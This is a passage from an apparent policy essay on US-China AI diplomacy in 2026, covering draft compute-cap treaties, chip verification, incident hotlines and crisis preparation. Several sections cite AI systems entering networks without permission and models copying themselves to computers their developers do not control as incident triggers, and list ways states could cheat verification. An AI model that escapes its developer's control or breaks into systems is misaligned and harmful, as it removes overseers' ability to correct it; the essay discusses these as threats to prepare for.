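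A dispute over distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) makes this worse. On 8 September, fifteen days before Xi arrived, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July.

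Sources disagree about how much distillation affects the balance between the two countries. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the United States could hope to widen its lead by cutting off access to American models, and would have less reason to accept limits on its own companies. Even if the other two are right and that hope is misplaced, it could still keep Washington from negotiating.

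The accusation also makes technical cooperation riskier for American officials to defend. Comparing tests of advanced models might show a rival what those models can do and how their makers control them. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the two countries could avoid this by starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, although he too thought distrust could hold them back.

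China has its own reasons for caution. It wants chips, and Pakistan warned at the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way of denying technology to others. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China can therefore present itself as the responsible AI power without accepting any limits the United States might propose. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after Shenzhen.

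None of this stopped the September agreement. The state visit went ahead despite the distillation accusation just before it. On 29 September a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The rivalry seems to limit what the two governments can agree on more than their willingness to meet.

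### Dates ahead

Several events in the next two months have known dates, so officials and advocates can prepare for them.

| Date | Event | How it could extend the window | How it could narrow or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | Fourth Trump-Xi meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami | The leaders could publish rules for the incident channel | Trade could take up the meeting |
| 31 December 2026 | Deadline for six American companies to form safety teams and hire outside auditors | Auditors could give the government better evidence about incidents | Officials could decide that the companies have solved the problem |
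| January 2027 | The trade truce expires | Another extension would keep the same officials meeting | A new tariff fight could stop the AI talks too |
| January 2027 | Democrats take control of both houses of Congress | Hearings could keep attention on AI incidents | Conflict with Congress could make Trump less willing to deal |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards due for the companies' internal controls | The standards could be a starting point for talks on testing | Weak standards could become the most that Washington will discuss |

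Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports deadlines that turn parts of the White House Accord into specific tasks for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

A lapse in the trade truce may be the more immediate danger. The AI talks grew out of the trade consultations, so they depend on a relationship that either president could damage in a dispute over soybeans or rare earths. If the truce lapses in January while the channel still has no agreed procedures, officials may have little to keep running. Miami is the leaders' last scheduled meeting before then, and AsiaOne reports that the tariff cuts and the future of the truce will probably be on the agenda as well.

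The new Congress can make companies answer questions in public, though it can't negotiate with China. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects hearings and subpoenas on AI, which could reveal incidents that companies have not disclosed. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents to the government would give American officials something to send through the channel. Passing one could take much of 2027, so it would help only if the window stays open longer than the truce now guarantees.

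## Preparing texts and verification

Seven months into the 2026 window, the United States and China still haven't published a definition of the incidents their new channel is supposed to cover. Experts could have drafted one years earlier, without knowing who would be president or what would alarm him. They can also prepare much of the text and most of the technical work behind any AI agreement in this way, and each part they finish early shortens the lead time.

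### What experts can finish in advance

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution to enforce them, and technical means of checking compliance. Experts can do most of the work on the rules and the technical means before any government is interested. They can define terms, propose thresholds, write obligations of different strengths, test inspection methods, and draft clauses on how to amend the agreement or leave it. Governments then have to choose among the options and decide who gets a veto.

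Wilkinson and colleagues want "off-the-shelf" agreements ready for a crisis that meet three conditions. States should already agree on the core of the text, meaning its scope, main obligations and language, and, in general terms, how to handle compliance. The rest should come in modules, so negotiators can pick the ones that suit the crisis. The agreement should also be able to use existing enforcement bodies.

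They also want states to agree in advance on red lines, which are kinds or levels of AI risk that nobody should accept, and on what to do when one is crossed. If someone used AI to design a biological weapon, for example, governments would start reporting the threat to one another without having to negotiate first. Red lines could also help define an incident for the US-China channel. The definition "An AI system entered a computer network without its owner's permission" would cover most of the cases companies disclosed in 2026.

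Wilkinson and colleagues suggest postponing disputes over enforcement, costs and sovereignty until governments approve the text. That makes it easier to start drafting in quiet times, but it leaves the hardest bargaining for the window. This matters little for a duty to warn other governments, which raises few such disputes, but it matters more for a cap on AI development, where those disputes are most of what governments would have to settle.

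### The seismologists in Geneva

The best precedent for building verification before a political agreement is the Group of Scientific Experts. The disarmament conference in Geneva set it up in 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, to study how countries could jointly detect underground nuclear explosions and tell them apart from earthquakes. Governments from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries sent seismologists. The group kept to technical questions and let politicians decide whether a test ban was a good idea.

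In 1980 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union broke off their own talks on a test ban, but the seismologists carried on. In late 1984 they ran a trial in which 37 countries exchanged basic measurements, such as the times at which seismic waves reached their stations. In a second trial, in 1991, they exchanged the full recordings and sent them to experimental data centres. They began a third in January 1995, a year after negotiations on the treaty started, and it became the prototype for the treaty's monitoring network.

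Diplomats finished the test ban in less than three years, partly because they didn't have to invent a monitoring system. The trials had also shown which stations sent poor data and where communications failed. Nobody could have learned this from a paper design. None of this helped much with ratification, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

The seismologists had two advantages that people working on AI lack. A seismometer in Norway could detect a Soviet explosion without Soviet permission, but nobody can detect a training run from abroad in a similar way. The seismologists' work was also still useful twenty years later, because a one-kiloton explosion shook the ground in 1996 just as it had in 1976.

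### Draft treaties for AI

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered an early draft of a moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a much more detailed draft. MIRI is an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI until people know how to make it safe.

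The draft limits how much computation developers may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Its unit for computing equipment is the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Part of the text | What the MIRI draft provides | What governments would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Twenty terms, including "training run" and "AI chips" | Precise lists of chips and manufacturing equipment |
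| Thresholds | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and international approval for anything above 10²² | The numbers, which are only best guesses |
| Obligations | Within 120 days, put every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility; stop research that leads towards superintelligence | Exactly which research has to stop |
| Verification | Inspectors on site, cameras, power measurements, and up to 20 short-notice inspections per country each year | Detailed procedures, and access to military sites |
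| Amendment | The director of the technical body can change a threshold at once for 30 days; keeping the change needs American and Chinese approval | Which other countries get a veto |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, during which the country removes or disables its large clusters | What to do if it leaves and keeps them |

Other members could respond to a serious violation with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't have the political will for any of this. They think the draft would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written.

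This can still fit the modular approach, because Scher and colleagues expect governments to spread the contents over several agreements. The parts do depend on one another, since a limit on training means little if nobody knows where the chips are. The paper describes one way to reach the agreements in stages. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. Later the two countries would open secure channels and notify each other before very large training runs. These stages resemble what Trump and Xi have been willing to discuss, so they are the parts most likely to be useful soon.

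Having a full text also makes mistakes easier to find. In the MIRI draft, a short-notice inspection needs the consensus of a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a similar inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Finding a problem like this now is much better than finding it during a crisis. The draft would save governments some writing, but they would still have to do nearly all the bargaining because it is one research group's proposal.

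### Checking how a rival uses its chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on published research and 18 expert interviews to examine how a government could check a rival's large AI projects, defined as those that use thousands of high-end chips for several months.

The process starts when organisations declare which large clusters they own and what they have used them for. The declarations of use include the training code, the data and the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). Inspectors then need to find out whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared chips were also used for something else, and whether there are large clusters that nobody declared.

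Inspectors can check whether a declared training run is genuine by rerunning randomly chosen pieces of it on computers they trust and comparing the results. They can then test the finished model against the agreement's rules.

Undeclared work on known chips should leave physical traces. Sensors would record the chips' power use and temperature, and devices called network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between them. If the declared work needed only 70% of the electricity the chips used, the chips were probably doing undeclared work too.

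To find hidden clusters, inspectors would track chips from the factory to their destruction, checking the location of a random sample. They could also learn about violations from whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying, which help answer the other three questions too.

All this would be unacceptable if it meant giving a rival the model. Baker and colleagues propose doing the sensitive tests in a small computing centre that both sides protect. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers, to be sure that nobody had rigged the test. The inspected country would control the building and everything that leaves it, to be sure that only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", got out. Some AI chips already have a feature for a similar purpose, called Confidential Computing, in which both sides approve a program in advance, put in encrypted data, and get back only the result. The UK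 AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic.

If these methods worked, they would answer much of the objection that China can't let outsiders see its companies' confidential models. But Chinese officials would still have to believe that the equipment contained no hidden way of copying the models.

### Ways to cheat

A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest of the four checks, so three excellent ones are of little use if the fourth is poor. Baker and colleagues discuss several ways out:

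- It could invent records of a training run that pass the spot checks.
- It could tamper with the security features of its own chips. In 2024 people found 55 weaknesses in the relevant technology from Intel and AMD, two leading chipmakers.
- It could hide a data centre underground, or spread the training over many small sites.
- It could keep the forbidden work small enough to disappear in the sensors' margin of error.

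Baker and colleagues answer this with six largely independent layers of verification. If each layer had a 30% chance of catching a violation and the layers were fully independent, a violation would escape all six about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). They wouldn't be fully independent, because a government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower scheme and the interviews.

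Large projects used to involve many people who might reveal what they knew. OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues warned that automation could reduce these numbers. That risk is more serious now that AI writes most of the leading companies' code.

Baker and colleagues' scheme also doesn't fit the MIRI draft very well. They mostly consider thousands of chips running for months, but at the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s would reach the draft's forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a secret cluster of 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be really difficult to find. The draft's limits are therefore stricter than anyone can yet check with confidence, and governments would have to raise them or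 accept more uncertainty.

### What still has to be built

Baker and colleagues found that many of the verification technologies had yet to be built or seriously tested. Engineers need to design network taps, sensors and tamper-proof cases for servers. Researchers need tests that expose fake training records, and better estimates of how much power a given job should use. Security features inside the chips would reveal the most, but if the existing features can't be trusted, owners might have to replace the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

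Baker and colleagues give no overall schedule. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip features that could resist a capable state. They hope that fitting these features to existing chips would take another one or two years, if inspectors already knew where the chips were. The two steps together would take three to seven years, longer than the 26 months the first AI window lasted. Less secure versions might be ready within months.

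Work in 2026 has made some progress without changing this picture. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how ready they are. Inspectors could already visit sites, monitor power use and study cloud companies' records. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips and proof of what a training run involved, were still in research and development in April. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes a simpler approach to part of the problem by monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world instead of every chip, which would need far fewer devices.

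The seismologists had decades of trials, and AI verification needs something similar. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests starting with American export controls. For example, an auditor could direct a live video tour of a foreign data centre to confirm that restricted chips are where the buyer said they would be. This work would be useful even if no treaty followed, which makes it easier to fund. But these controls exist partly to keep chips from China, so Beijing is unlikely to trust methods that only American officials have tested.

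Governments could adopt a cap before verification technology is ready, but it would be cruder. The MIRI draft requires owners to switch off their chips wherever inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. Anyone can check today whether chips are off, but this rule would also stop harmless work, which would make a cap much harder to accept. Verification research therefore helps catch cheats and also reduces what each country has to give up.

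### How a threshold goes out of date

A definition of "training run" may remain usable for ten years, but a threshold based on computing power starts to weaken as soon as it is written. Developers keep finding more efficient methods, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year.

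The MIRI draft's numbers show what this means. It lets anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring, partly because that many chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose governments had adopted the draft when it came out but did nothing to slow research. If *t* is the number of years since then, the computation needed for the same capability would be

C(*t*) = 10²⁴ / 3^*t*.

| Years since drafting | Computation for the same capability | Time needed on 16 H100s |
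|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 27 days |

After three years, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could build in four weeks what the drafters had expected to take two years. To keep the same protection, governments would have to cut the permitted cluster from 16 chips to less than one. The MIRI draft schedules a review conference every three years, so this would all happen before the first one.

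Costs are falling even faster. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the two years in the table would shrink to eight weeks after one year and to eight hours after three. But this figure describes the cost of getting a result from AI, and the computation needed for training may not fall as quickly, so it is safer to treat the figure as a warning than as a forecast for training thresholds. It matters more directly for rules on how people use AI, because a dangerous task that only a rich organisation can afford today could soon be cheap.

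Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A threshold that looks safe at one meeting can therefore be far too high by the next.

Drafters can partly deal with this in several ways. They can put the numbers in an annex that officials can change without another ratification. The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They can also write in a threshold that falls automatically each year, so that governments have to agree to stop the decline rather than to make each cut. This would help for a few years, but eventually the limit would reach ordinary computers.

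A threshold based on what a model can do would stay useful for longer, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer one. But they object that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and after training the dangerous system may already exist. This is why their draft also restricts research into better methods. If that restriction worked, it would slow the decline in the table, but it would mean supervising thousands of scientists, and many governments that could accept a limit on chips would refuse to do this.

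Baker and colleagues are less ambitious. They think controlling computation probably cannot prevent a particular capability forever. Verification could instead show governments what the newest systems can do and give them time to prepare defences before everyone has those capabilities. On this view, a compute threshold is worth having even if it lasts only a few years, provided governments use those years to prepare.

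### Whether anyone can cap a general-purpose technology

Sceptics say that arms control is the wrong model because AI is a general-purpose technology. Diplomats could count missiles, which have one use, but the same AI system may help a hospital, a bank and an army, and anyone can copy it in minutes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed out in 2023. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons. AI is digital and doesn't need the same huge physical infrastructure. It also changes so fast that the systems a text covers may be obsolete by the time negotiators finish it.

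Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show that an AI model will be harmful.

The objection is right about models but mostly wrong about the equipment that produces them. The most advanced chips depend on a few Taiwanese factories and on Dutch machines, so inspectors could monitor production at a few sites. Data centres with 100,000 chips are visible from their size and electricity use. Inspectors can count chips and measure power, much as they once counted missiles and measured neutrons. Leading developers use thousands of chips, so it seems unlikely that small laboratories and clusters are enough.

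A technology with many peaceful uses can still be controlled. Uranium fuels power stations, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities to make sure it doesn't go into weapons. Chemical weapons inspectors visit ordinary commercial plants. In both cases, governments control particular uses and leave the technology legal. CNAS argues that banning all military AI is probably infeasible, but that states could prohibit or regulate specific uses. It finds that simple, clear rules work best because each side can tell what the other has promised.

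The objection is partly right. Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are being used for, so the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe is much more complicated than counting missiles. The scheme also offers little protection against small-scale misuse of an existing model, because a cap on training can't undo the release of a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

The objection also gets stronger with time. While the most dangerous AI work needs enormous data centres, inspectors have a limited number of large sites to watch, as they do with nuclear technology. As the necessary computation shrinks, the number of possible sites would grow until there were too many to check, as with germ weapons. A verified cap is therefore technically possible only for a limited time, regardless of how long the political window stays open. Incident warnings don't have this problem, because a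 government can report that an AI system broke into a hospital's computers without anyone counting the chips it ran on.

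## Preparing institutions, channels and coalitions

A warning that an AI system has broken into a hospital's computers is useful only if it reaches someone who understands it and has the power to act. Neither the United States nor China seems to have settled who that is. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that help govern advanced AI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models, deciding on their release or talking with Beijing about risk. China also divides the work among many ministries and agencies. Governments can draft a treaty and set it aside until it is needed, but they have to staff an institution and give it legal powers before the emergency.

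### Who may act in a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues want the government institutes that test AI models to have formal duties in a crisis, with secure funding and staff close to political leaders. They also want each government to write emergency powers that take effect automatically when a defined trigger occurs. Officials could then demand data from a company, restrict a system temporarily and open international channels, subject to courts and strict transparency rules. If a law listed "a model has copied itself to computers its developer doesn't control" as a trigger, officials would only have to establish that this had happened, without arguing about whether it was serious enough.

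Such powers depend on companies reporting incidents to the government quickly. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points to American nuclear power stations, which must notify their regulator of an incident within 1 to 24 hours, depending on its severity. It proposes named contacts at each AI company and at the responsible agency, with 24-hour emergency phone lines. Without such a system, Australia waited three months to hear about the Medicare breach.

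Governments usually decide what to prepare for by ranking dangers by likelihood and impact. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, think this works badly for AI. They give the example of Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. They would rather governments considered many different scenarios and asked what they must be able to do in each. For example, a government could ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers, which agency would be in charge, and what law would let that agency shut the model down.

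In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 possible government capabilities against scenarios involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and seizures of power. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries helped in the widest range of scenarios. But mobilising institutions was rated able to stop the crisis in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model. Coordination is therefore nearly always useful, but someone still needs the means to switch the system off. The researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings per capability, and rightly treat the ranking as tentative.

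China has a general emergency system to build on. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), its emergency law covers prevention through reconstruction, and the 2025 national response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the network of safety institutes could host cross-border rapid-response teams. China isn't a member of the network, so the teams would need another way to reach Beijing in the most dangerous case, an incident involving both leading AI powers.

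### What triggers an alert

Before 1963 the Soviet ambassador in Washington sent urgent messages by telegraph. According to Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, he later recalled praying that the messenger wouldn't stop on the way to chat with a girl. The Cuban missile crisis persuaded both governments to set up a direct line, and in 1971 they agreed to use it to report nuclear accidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, places the new US-Chinese AI channel in the same tradition. She calls it a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other without limiting what either may build.

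Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh make the most detailed proposal for the channel in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written after the May 2026 summit. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems and would handle clearly hostile acts by a state outside the channel.

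*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses eight criteria to sort incidents into three outcomes: escalate (countries must coordinate), alert (they should share information or offer support) and discard. Three kinds of event trigger escalation immediately, even if nobody has been hurt: a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, someone steals a model's weights, or the developer loses control of a model. This idea comes from international health rules, under which even a single case of smallpox must be reported. Other criteria catch near misses and group small incidents that share a cause.

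Gomez and colleagues tested the mental health case, but the other entries in this table are judgements about how each approach would apply.

| Event | Elmgren and Koh | Gomez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a leading model's weights, with no known harm yet | Notify if the weights are spreading uncontrollably | Escalate |
| An AI agent enters a foreign government's website and does little damage | Probably no notification | Probably an alert, as a near miss |
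| Chatbots gradually harm the mental health of many users | No notification | Escalate |
| A military drone malfunctions near the other country's forces | Unclear | Discard, if the rules exclude military AI |

Elmgren and Koh's definition would probably miss most of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026, because the damage was small. The broader scheme would catch more of them, but a real emergency could get lost among routine messages. Requiring a call for a short list of events and saving everything else for regular meetings would avoid much of this problem.

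Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten incidents and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The discarded cases included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Gomez and colleagues also found gaps in existing laws. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it causes death, injury or property damage. A company can detect the theft but may never learn of the harm, so a channel that relied on such reports could provide no warning when one would be most useful.

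### Who sends and receives it

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end, with technical support from the government's AI testing centre, and that China's foreign ministry work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. They base this partly on the American centre that exchanges nuclear notifications, which a diplomat runs with a military officer as deputy. For AI, the deputy would come from the testing centre. The proposal looked more promising in the spring than it does now, because the testing centre had no permanent leader in November and the Treasury has led the talks with China.

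Each end of the line needs both a diplomat and a technical expert, whoever runs it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say that the 2024 Geneva talks stalled because political officials on one side faced technical ones on the other. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because they expect military links to be more vulnerable to political shocks. Officials also need 48 hours' notice to arrange a call on the existing defence line. But a civilian channel wouldn't cover Ruhl's example of an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would handle cases like this through the existing defence channels, adapted for AI.

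### What it says, and how to know it is genuine

Elmgren and Koh want alerts to contain technical facts and leave out blame and secret intelligence. They mention the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* as one basis for a standard form. A first message could be very short:

- what happened, when, and whether it is still happening
- which systems and countries it affects
- what the sender has done to contain it
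- what the sender doesn't know yet
- what help it wants, and when it will report again

The sender should leave out working details of any software flaw, because the recipient could exploit them. It also shouldn't wait for a complete explanation. After a nuclear accident, an early report that radiation is spreading is more useful than a full one a week later, and the same is probably true when a model is attacking power grids.

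Elmgren and Koh don't explain how the recipient would know an alert was genuine. The 1963 line carried encrypted text, and each government delivered its coding tapes through its embassy in the other's capital, so an outsider couldn't easily forge a message. A modern channel could use digital signatures, with officials exchanging the keys in person, and a second route for confirming anything urgent. A familiar voice on the telephone is no longer good evidence of who is calling, since AI can imitate it. The equipment should also be separate from ordinary government networks, which the incident itself may have compromised. These measures would prove who sent the message, but the recipient would still have to judge whether it was true.

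### Keeping the line in use

China did not answer American calls on the leaders' hotline after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the Chinese military did not connect a 2023 call from the American defence secretary to his counterpart about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Ruhl describes a more successful use of the defence line in 2020, when the top American general reportedly assured China that no attack was coming.

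Elmgren and Koh's remedy is to use the channel routinely. Operators of the Cold War hotline sent test messages every hour. American and Chinese staff could exchange practice alerts each month and sometimes rehearse a whole invented incident, starting with a call from a company. Godek and Elmgren would add a review after each real incident, as part of a standing dialogue modelled on the two countries' regular talks about safety at sea.

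Practice would find wrong numbers and bad translations, but it can't make a government answer when it has chosen not to for political reasons. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and even the climate. A technical line might survive such a dispute better than ministers' meetings do, but there is no guarantee.

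### Talks between experts

Unofficial meetings between experts, known as "Track II", can continue when officials can't talk. Kimmel cites a count of 12 such meetings on AI safety between China and the West. In *Ahead of Beijing*, for example, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe travelling to China two weeks before the May summit to discuss the risk of losing control of AI.

Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial (Track II) AI talks to rate 12 possible topics for official negotiations. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II participants were more hopeful about almost every topic. This gap may reflect a real difference in experience, but the sample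 of thirteen people, reached mostly through personal contacts, is too limited to show which group is right.

Some historical evidence suggests that expert contacts matter. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) describe how American scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on specific policy goals, kept up links with Soviet colleagues and helped to change officials' minds before the ABM Treaty of 1972. But such experts can't commit a government to anything. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Asialink), Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, calls unofficial talks valuable but no substitute for official ones.

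### Explaining an event within days

After an incident, people will quickly start arguing about what it means. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to rehearse public explanations in crisis exercises and to prepare joint investigations, so that several countries can publish one account of the cause. They also want AI companies to set up emergency lines to governments and to each other. A company that is reluctant to share information for competitive reasons could provide anonymous or combined data that reveals a pattern without exposing its products.

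Advocates outside government also need to act quickly. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a research project that has only begun to publish, starts from the hypothesis that people worried about AI could influence policy much more after a crisis if they prepared earlier. It recommends getting to know legislators' staff over years, circulating definitions of the problem in advance, and keeping proposals short enough to start a negotiation.

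Some American responses to crises drew on proposals that already existed. The bank rescue of 2008 grew out of a three-page Treasury proposal written months before the crash. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on more than 80 recommendations that a commission had published nine months before a major hack came to light. Surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the September 2001 attacks.

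But all three came from people with relationships inside government, as the project acknowledges, so they are weak evidence about what outsiders can do. They are also all cases where preparation worked, with no count of the prepared proposals that failed. The project says that "very little work exists" on how researchers and advocates should communicate when a crisis opens a window, even outside AI. The Harvard study behind the Nunn-Lugar programme is better evidence about outsiders, though the people who wrote it had unusually good access to the Senate.

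### Agreeing for different reasons

A coalition that must first agree on its whole philosophy won't be ready within days. Stix and Maas propose that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about future catastrophe use "incompletely theorized agreements", an idea from constitutional law. Groups agree on a practical measure and leave the deeper reasons unsettled. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way. The approach makes sense when the disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent.

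Groups with different concerns could support the same form for reporting AI incidents. A patients' group might want it because a faulty system could harm people in hospital, a bank regulator because one failure could spread through the financial system, and a safety researcher because small losses of control may come before a large one. The American and Chinese governments can also support the same reporting for different reasons. Lonergan notes that China also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule, a concern Washington doesn't share, but both governments could still want to hear about a stolen model.

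Stix and Maas acknowledge that coalition partners may discover at a bad moment that they want different things, and that a hurried agreement can cut short a discussion that would have produced a better policy. They also note that a badly written agreement may contain only vague principles, such as a promise to develop AI responsibly. Leicht's account of California's SB 1047 adds the risk that each new ally brings its own opponents. It therefore seems safer to agree on one specific measure than to form a permanent alliance.

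### Waiting for a window, or talking all the time

Governments can prepare a proposal and wait for a window, or they can negotiate continuously, even without progress, so that they can act as soon as relations improve. Sokov recommends continuous negotiation, and his best example is the first nuclear test ban.

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain began test-ban talks in 1958 and stopped testing while they negotiated. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, attributes the talks' troubles to doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing, and each side's wish to look better than the other in public. The pause ended when Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. Delegations kept meeting, with no real prospect of success. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments, and all three countries signed the Limited Test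 Ban Treaty the following August.

They could move this fast because years of argument had shown them that they couldn't agree on how to inspect for underground tests, so the treaty left those tests out. The United States and Britain had also proposed a draft of a partial ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis, so the prepared text contributed to the success as well as the years of talks.

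Standing talks save the time that governments otherwise spend arranging to meet. Biden and Xi's officials needed six months to hold their first AI meeting. If windows last six months on average, as in the earlier illustrative model, only 37% would still be open by then. Sokov adds that negotiators who meet daily learn the reasons for the other side's positions and come to trust each other personally. AI talks held every few months won't give negotiators much chance to do either.

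Continuous talks, unlike a draft prepared in advance, require both governments to take part, and either can use the talks to delay. Kimmel reports that some American hawks expect China to do this. Talks can also stall. Negotiations on conventional forces in Europe made little progress from the 1970s until governments gave them a new mandate in the mid-1980s, which led to a treaty in 1990. Advocates can't make two governments negotiate, but they can prepare a text and keep experts in touch on their own. Where official talks already exist, as they now do between Washington and Beijing, keeping them going is probably more useful than writing another draft.

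### Objections to planning around crises

Rules made in an emergency are often bad, and some are illiberal. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend writing the limits on emergency powers beforehand. Preparing in advance is only a partial solution, since it also made the surveillance measures of 2001 easier to pass. Drafters should therefore include court oversight, public reporting and an expiry date in the text, and publish it early enough for opponents to criticise it.

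Advocates who wait with a plan may also seem to welcome the disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" to an agreement reached before any crisis. Advocates will answer this charge more convincingly if they focus on measures that also prevent or limit harm than if they propose something useful only after many people have died. An incident channel is one such measure, because an early warning might stop a failure from spreading.

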